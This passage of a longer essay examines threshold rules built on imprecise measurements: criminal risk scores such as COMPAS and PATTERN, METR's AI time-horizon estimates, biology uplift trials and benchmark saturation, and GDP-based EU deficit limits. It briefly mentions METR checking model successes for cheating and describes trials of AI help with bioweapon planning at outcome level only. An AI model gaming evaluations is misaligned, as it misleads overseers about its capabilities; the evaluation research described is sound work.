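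Harcourt also argues that prediction could increase crime. If the threat of arrest does little to deter the group the police concentrate on, and the other group offends much more when left alone, the extra offences may outnumber those the police prevent. Moskos, reviewing the book, finds this intriguing in theory but doubts that it happens much in practice. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), an economist's reply, argues that profiling is always efficient if the authorities do it properly, and that the ratchet effect rests on questionable assumptions.

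His remaining objection is about justice. People may think that a sentence should depend on what someone did, but a risk score makes it depend partly on what similar people went on to do. A more accurate score would not answer this objection, just as a higher offer for their land would not have satisfied the Yavapai.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for people assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with whether people reoffended over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and calculated two error rates for each racial group. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had been predicted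 to, out of all those who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended but had not been predicted to, out of all those who did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

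Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same for black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, similar shares of each group reoffended. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the accusation of bias. They found that each score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration.

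Chouldechova (2016) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two findings were compatible. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Combined with the error rates, those figures imply that flagged defendants reoffended at nearly equal rates, about 62 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

ProPublica's data mistakenly included some reoffenders whose assessments were less than two years old. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It also made the share of flagged people who reoffended too high. But the mistake barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who had the same outcome, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

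### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *N* × *p* will reoffend, and the score flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of harmless people flagged, and dividing by the number of harmless people, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives Chouldechova's identity:

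FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if two groups of 600 people both have a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate.

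| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 117 |
| Harmless people flagged | 130 | 78 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 130 ÷ 300 = 43% | 78 ÷ 420 = 19% |

The second group has a lower false positive rate because fewer of its members are wrongly flagged and more of them would not reoffend. A developer could redesign the score to give both groups a false positive rate of 19 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent. But then 78 per cent of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, against 60 per cent in the second, and a judge would have reason to treat two defendants with the same label differently if they came from different groups.

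Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that give probabilities. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge's own estimates, so getting rid of scores would not remove the conflict.

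Choosing another cut-off doesn't remove the differences in error rates. In a longer version of the paper, Chouldechova (2017) also found large differences when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, the cut-off some critics thought ProPublica should have used. The differences persisted among people facing minor charges with few previous offences. If a court gave a year in prison to everyone with a score above 4 and none to anyone else, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 2.6 months more on average than white ones. No court used COMPAS so crudely, but the example shows how a calibrated score can still lead to unequal punishment of people who would not reoffend.

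Both sides relied on arrest records, which are only a proxy for crime. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. A score that accurately predicts arrests will then be higher for people in the first neighbourhood, and it will pass a calibration test against the same records. The identity is true whatever the outcome data measure, but nobody can use it to tell whether a difference in base rates comes from behaviour or policing.

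### What judges did with the scores

Most risk tools leave the decision to a person, so their effect depends on how far that person follows them. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, and two years later it adopted the PSA. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), with a larger increase among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared because judges had gone back to their old habits. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, found that the number of people who actually got out before trial had risen only slightly.

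Virginia provides a more detailed example of overrides. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the legislature set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 offenders and built a score from factors such as age, sex, employment and previous convictions. It then chose the cut-off that would select the lowest-risk quarter. From July 2002, the cover sheet for a defendant below the cut-off had a ticked box recommending alternative punishment.

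Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for recommending alternative punishment with those just above it, the method Keys and colleagues had used at a credit score of 620. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the defendants who had one received alternative punishment. Judges did not have to explain ignoring the recommendation, because the ordinary sentence remained within the state's guidelines.

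Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a fall. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Some of the judges' departures from the tool therefore reflected a different view of what sentences are for, rather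 than a failure to use the prediction. Reoffending was also hard to predict, and even the best model that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3 per cent of the variation.

Across Virginia, the gap between black and white defendants did not clearly change, but it widened in the courts that used the score most. This was partly because judges there made exceptions more often for white defendants with high scores than for black defendants with the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had followed the tool strictly, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

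*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) also examines why decision-makers so often fail to use risk scores consistently. Testing a score on old records measures how well it predicts, but not how people will use it.

### A secret formula in court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges including fleeing the police in a car used in a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could check a score whose formula was secret, that the score described groups instead of individuals, and that it took account of sex.

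In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had other grounds for it and Loomis could at least check the answers that went into his COMPAS score. But it ruled that courts may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings about the tool's secret formula, its reliance on group data and doubts about how it classifies minority offenders. Stevenson and Doleac note that courts have placed few restrictions on these tools.

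The Wisconsin ruling assumes that a judge can read "high risk" and give it only limited weight. A judge can usually comply by giving another reason for the sentence. In the later SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice asked how lenders actually used the credit score, which is a harder test for the supplier of an advisory score to pass.

### PATTERN and its moving cut-offs

Risk scores have more direct consequences in federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess each federal prisoner's risk. The department built a tool called PATTERN, which sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk, with separate scales for men and women. Eligible prisoners earn time credits through courses and work, but generally only those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison early. The boundary between low and medium is therefore a policy trigger,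 though a prisoner above it can ask the warden for an exception.

The department published PATTERN in July 2019 and revised it in January 2020. The revision dropped, for example, the credit for voluntary surrender, which critics thought favoured white defendants. Later reviews found errors that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. They also found that the scale for general reoffending overstated the risk of black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. In 2022 the department introduced a corrected version with new cut-offs, so some prisoners changed category without having done anything differently.

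PATTERN was already affecting people's freedom when its makers found basic mistakes in it. But unlike COMPAS, it had to be reviewed every year by law, and its points were public, so outsiders could argue about particular items.

### Reformers change their minds

Many opponents of cash bail had welcomed risk scores, because judges who released people according to risk would no longer jail them for being poor. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a group that campaigned for bail reform, promoted the tools for years. It withdrew its support in February 2020, saying that the tools could not be part of a fair system because their data reflected unequal policing and judges could detain people despite a low score. In its survey of 91 jurisdictions a year earlier, 73 per cent used a tool to help decide whom to release or detain. In November 2020, Californian voters rejected a law that would have replaced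 cash bail with risk assessment, after opposition from bail companies and some civil rights groups.

The tools remain in use. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did. Illinois, which abolished cash bail in 2023, lets judges consult a risk tool but not rely on it alone to detain someone, which is close to Burgess's advice of 1936. PATTERN was still in use in 2025. In February 2026, federal regulations still included the salient factor score for prisoners convicted under District of Columbia law. A score of 8 to 10 added nothing to the total that guides release, and a score of 0 to 3 added three points. Sociologists are still studying how judges handle such scores in bail hearings, for example in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025).

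### Which mistake is worse

A parole board that uses a cut-off has to decide, openly or not, how many harmless people it is willing to hold in order to stop one who would reoffend. Let *k* be the cost of wrongly releasing someone, relative to a cost of 1 for wrongly refusing. If the prisoner's risk is *p*, release has an expected cost of *p* × *k* and refusal has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The board should refuse when the first is larger, which means when

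*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a *k* of 0.1. These values lead to very different policies when applied to the 1,000 men in Burgess's table.

| *k* | Refuse if the risk is above | Men refused | Refused, though they would have kept to their parole | Released, but violate parole |
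|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 285 |
| 1 | 50% | 110 | 34 | 209 |
| 2.6 | 28% | 485 | 253 | 53 |
| 15 | 6% | 792 | 511 | 4 |

The prisoners and their scores are the same in every row. A better table would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the board would still have to choose a row. Similarly, better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake for an AI company, but the company would still have to decide where to set its capability threshold.

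The consequences of an error may also differ for the judge and the public. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could recommend longer sentences for those with high scores but could not recommend shorter ones for those with low scores, yet sentences for rape fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

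Some cut-offs come from a quota, as Virginia's 25 per cent did, rather than from a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If a board had released only the safest quarter of Burgess's men, its cut-off would have fallen among those with 13 points, of whom 8.8 per cent violated parole. That cut-off is right if one violation is as bad as refusing parole to about ten men who would not have violated it, but a board following a quota would not have had to defend that ratio.

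## How precisely AI capabilities can be measured against a threshold

Burgess could check his parole table against what a thousand men did after their release, but evaluators can't check a threshold for biological weapons against outcomes. They have to infer from tests whether a model has reached it, and the tests can be wrong by a wide margin. The best-documented margin of error is for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

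### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

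The model then tries each task several times, and METR checks the successes for cheating. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's success rates:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ).

Here *t* is the length of the task and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 per cent, so *h* is the time horizon. In early 2026 METR put *h* at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure. A β of 0.6 roughly fits METR's results for that model and gives these predictions.

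| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so task length is only a loose guide to whether the model will succeed. A model with a 12-hour horizon can also succeed consistently at some 12-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks that were about as long as its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

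The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person who is new to the project. The AI usually finishes several times faster. An engineer who already knows the program might also need far less time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a day and a half of that engineer's work.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed.

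The estimated trend also changed, from a doubling of the time horizon every 109 days since 2024 on the old tasks to a doubling every 89 days on the new ones. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 10 and the second by about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Two months later METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction turns 15 hours into 12. If a policy had imposed a duty at 13 hours, a company could have been subject to it in February and free of it in March without any new test.

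By then models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. A company needs such a limit to show that its model is below a threshold. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

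On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It puts public models' time horizons at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

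The new figure is hard to reconcile with the old one, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have grown to more than 50 by October. Perhaps the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length, or the February estimate was about double the true value.

### Twelve hours, or 5, or 66

The statistics allowed for an error of that size. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, an evaluator could not honestly have said whether the model had crossed it, because the best estimate was half that but the interval extended well above it. The same would have been true of a trigger at 6 hours or at 60. The top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or roughly thirteen months of progress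 at the November rate.

The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that were difficult for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

In a March 2026 analysis, METR examined how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on choices that a reasonable analyst could have made differently. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of tasks on improving machine-learning programs, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

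Opus 4.6 would have received a lower score if it had failed fewer easy tasks. It occasionally failed at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the 50 per cent point to longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that about 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest, which is another case of the regressional failure. Its very tentative correction for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent. But METR also ignores the attempts in which people failed, and *Robustness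 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting them would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is more robust. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. A rule about the pace of progress would therefore rest on firmer evidence than a rule about its level, provided that METR keeps the same tasks. Even then, equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data on 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30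 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Evaluation also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, and a thorough study can take months. If an evaluation lasts three months while horizons double every 3.6, then by the end

growth in the leading horizon = 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8.

If evaluators take three months to report that the best model had a horizon of 15 hours, the best model by then probably has a horizon of 27 hours.

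### What benchmark scores leave out

More tasks would narrow METR's interval, but they would not show that the tasks measure the right thing. AI benchmarks in general have weak construct validity. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning, whose definition was missing or disputed. More than a quarter used questions chosen for convenience, such as those from an existing exam. If the exam was written for students without calculators, its questions will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward ones.

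Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. That matters a good deal near a cut-off. If a model gets 96 per cent on a test of 500 questions, its score could easily have been 1.7 points higher or lower by chance, so whether it reaches a trigger at 95 per cent depends partly on which questions the test's makers picked.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that their scores no longer distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Those with secret questions were not detectably less likely to be, which suggests that real improvement in models can saturate a benchmark even when its questions have not leaked. Benchmarks written by experts took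 longer to saturate than those written by paid online workers.

When models saturate a test, researchers who compare them need a harder one. Saturation is a more serious problem for a company trying to show that a model is not dangerous, because once the model passes every quick test, the company is in what Anthropic called the zone of ambiguity.

### Do the models help novices in a laboratory?

In biology, several groups have gone beyond quick tests by running uplift trials, in which some volunteers can use an AI model and a control group can use only the internet.

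Trials using written or computer-based tasks have found that access to AI has large effects. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as the control group. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

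*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet only. Participants attempted five procedures that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

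| | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core procedures | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, though the difference was well within what chance would produce. It did better at four of the five individual procedures, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical procedure 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

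Too few people finished in either group for the trial to show that the models were harmless. If AI had really doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. A policy trigger at "doubles a novice's chance of success" would have had the same problem as the 24-hour trigger, because the interval extended from below no effect to above the limit. The trial does show that a fourfold advantage on a computer can become barely detectable at a laboratory bench, where people have to use their hands and notice their own mistakes.

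The result was also out of date when it appeared in February 2026, because the participants had used models from the middle of 2025. At that time, a leading model's time horizon on software tasks was about two hours. By February, METR's best estimate for the leading model was twelve hours. These horizons don't measure skill in biology, but the help models give with laboratory work may well have improved too.

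### Short horizons on real work

Thresholds for automated AI research raise the same transfer problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Research at an AI company is messier, and two companies have published data on how models perform on it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on benchmarks that favour tidy tasks, and that the gap between those forecasts and real work is growing.

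Naam's long horizons are extrapolations from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements, so an error in that conversion would also affect the ratios. The ratios also depend on the choice of 80 per cent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. A tenfold gap is still large, but it is much smaller than 33 or 41.

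Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Even a few such tasks can badly distort an 80 per cent horizon. If 15 per cent of tasks of every length were impossible, a model with the 12-hour curve above would have to succeed at 0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 94 per cent of the possible tasks to succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks. The curve reaches 94 per cent only at about 7 minutes, so the 80 per cent horizon would fall from 71 minutes to about 7. The 50 per cent horizon would fall much less, from 12 hours to between 6 and 7. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tasks were impossible, so impossible tasks could account for much of the gap or very little of it.

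Naam's central point still holds after these corrections, because OpenAI reported that its models do worse on jobs from its own staff than on METR's original tasks. Performance also varies widely by type of work, as the subtitle of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), "The jagged frontier", suggests. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. A single time horizon for "AI research" hides that difference by averaging across types of work.

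METR does not dispute that its tasks are cleaner than real work. It has found that models do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November update therefore included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored, and that none was good enough for METR to use. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. METR has too few of these tasks to fit a trend, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

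Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore warns that the recent acceleration on its measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, may not extend to work harder to verify. If so, the horizon overstates how close models are to automating research, and a trigger based on it would fire too early.

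The error could also run the other way. Cotra points out that few long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour of debugging is. A year of software development consists mostly of shorter jobs that a team can divide, so a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since splitting up a big project well is also a long task. But if it worked even fairly well, a trigger at 1,000 hours would come far too late.

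Directly measuring AI's effect on research avoids some of these problems, but people still disagreed about when Anthropic crossed its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. In early November, Anthropic was still writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that the company had already met it.

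### Who pays for a wrong answer

A threshold rule has to specify what happens while the evidence can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. For the 24-hour trigger, suppose that intervals stay as wide in proportion as the one for Opus 4.6. A cautious rule would take effect as soon as the top of the interval reached 24 hours, at a best estimate of about 4.4 hours. A rule that required proof would take effect only once the whole interval was above 24 hours, at a best estimate of about 54 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would be about thirteen months later. The bills before Congress that put the burden of proof on the developer or on the government would affect the timing of action in the same way, whatever threshold they might contain.

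A false alarm first harms the developer, which loses sales while it adds safeguards or waits, and less careful competitors may catch up. Customers, including people who would have used the model for medical research, also go without it or find it restricted, and safeguards block legitimate questions from biologists. Several false alarms would also make the next warning less credible. Most of these losses are visible within months, and the people affected know who is responsible.

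A miss could harm people who never used the model and had no say in its release. The developer would bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost trust, but no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Some misses are also irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the model's weights once it has published them or someone has stolen them.

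The best decision depends on who pays for the damage, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose an unnecessary delay would cost a company $1 billion, and releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, $5 billion of it paid by the company. By the parole board's formula, a decision-maker who counted all the damage would hold the model back if the chance that it was dangerous was above 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 1 per cent. The company, counting only its own losses, would hold it back above 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. Between those two probabilities, the company would release a model that the public would want held back. Measurements as rough as those for time horizons or laboratory uplift would seldom be precise enough to prove the company wrong.

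## GDP and deficit limits: who defines and reports the number

METR's time-horizon estimates for the same models changed when it changed its set of tasks. Similarly, a country's GDP can change when statisticians change what they include in it. Such a change can have legal consequences in the European Union, whose limits on deficits and debt relative to GDP depend on figures that each member reports itself.

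### What goes into GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces for final use in a year. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for €1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for €2, and the baker sells the bread for €5. The three sales come to €8, but they add only €5 to GDP, because the price of the bread already covers the wheat and the flour. Statisticians can calculate the total from spending:

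GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

They can also add up the incomes that people and companies earn from production, which should give the same total. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them at cost. If a country doubles its teachers' pay, its GDP in current prices rises even if the pupils learn nothing more.

American officials began to need such figures during the Depression. Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would end it, but the government lacked the information to decide where to spend the money, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). In 1932 the Senate asked for a report, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the work. The Senate received the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) in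 January 1934. It showed that the country's income had fallen by about half in three years.

Kuznets knew that income was a proxy. His article "National Income" in the *Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press) extended the idea of national income to the satisfaction people get from their economic activity. Nobody could measure that satisfaction, so he used the cruder measures of income received and consumed. In the Senate report he warned readers against treating a 30 per cent fall in national income as a 30 per cent fall in welfare. Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a network of economists, quotes another careless inference he described, that a country with twice the income of another "can carry a debt burden double in size". The EU's debt limit rests on roughly that assumption, because it is the same share of GDP for every member.

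Kuznets later wanted national income to leave out harmful or wasteful spending, beginning with armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why this idea lost. The president would soon need to know how much the economy could produce in total, and a measure that fell whenever the government bought tanks would have been useless for that. In 1942 Kuznets worked for the War Production Board, where he helped show that the armed forces had ordered more than American factories could make. Total output was a good measure for that purpose. It is a much weaker measure of how well people live, but governments went on using it for both.

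In Britain, James Meade and Richard Stone drew up similar wartime accounts with John Maynard Keynes's encouragement. Stone then led the work on the first international standard, the UN's System of National Accounts of 1953. The UN has revised it several times, most recently in 2025.

### Choices and revisions

GDP includes a nanny's wages but not the care that parents give their own children. The UK's statistical office valued unpaid household work in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, equivalent to 63 per cent of GDP. Statisticians leave this work out partly for convenience, since nobody records a price for it, but they do include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants.

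Before 1993, GDP standards counted most of what banks earn from the gap between their lending and deposit rates as a cost of producing other things, so it added nothing to GDP. The 1993 standard counted part of it as a service that customers buy. When lending became riskier in the financial crisis, that gap widened, and official figures showed British finance growing at its fastest recorded pace in the last quarter of 2008, while the government was rescuing banks.

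The 2008 international standard for national accounts reclassified research spending from a running cost to an investment, like buying a new machine. When the United States adopted this and some smaller changes in 2013, its estimate of GDP for 2012 rose by 3.6 per cent. Nigeria had been calculating its GDP from the structure of its economy in 1990, and when it updated this in 2014, its estimate rose by 89 per cent.

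In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26 per cent in 2015. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to Ireland for tax reasons, so profits from products made and sold elsewhere counted as Irish output. The statisticians had followed the international rules. Public debt fell from about 104 to 77 per cent of GDP, although the amount owed was almost the same as a year earlier.

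The Irish statisticians responded with a substitute called modified gross national income. It leaves out the profits of companies that have only moved their headquarters to Ireland, and the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft. On this measure the Irish economy of 2016 was about a third smaller, and the public debt was 106 per cent of income instead of 73 per cent of GDP.

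### A treaty limit devised in an hour

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set limits of 3 per cent of GDP for a government's yearly deficit and 60 per cent for its total debt. A country that exceeds the deficit limit can face an "excessive deficit procedure", in which the European Commission proposes how quickly the country should cut its deficit and the finance ministers of the member states vote on the proposal. A country in the euro that does not comply can be fined.

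ENSAE's *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*, a notice for a talk at the French school of statistics, traces the 3 per cent limit to an office of the French finance ministry in 1981, a decade before the treaty. President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule to cite when ministers asked for money. Abeille and a colleague chose the deficit as a share of GDP because it sounded like economics, then settled on 3 per cent because 1 was out of reach and 2 was too tight. The figure was "born on the back of the envelope, without any theoretical reflection", Abeille says in CounterPunch's *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014). The army engineers Porter describes had used numbers in much the same way, to refuse powerful people without seeming to act on their own preferences.

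When a journalist asked the Commission which documents justified the limit, a spokesperson replied that it was "not really scientific", according to Bruxelles2's *The 3% bar*. There is an argument for it, though. If a government runs the same deficit every year, its debt settles at roughly
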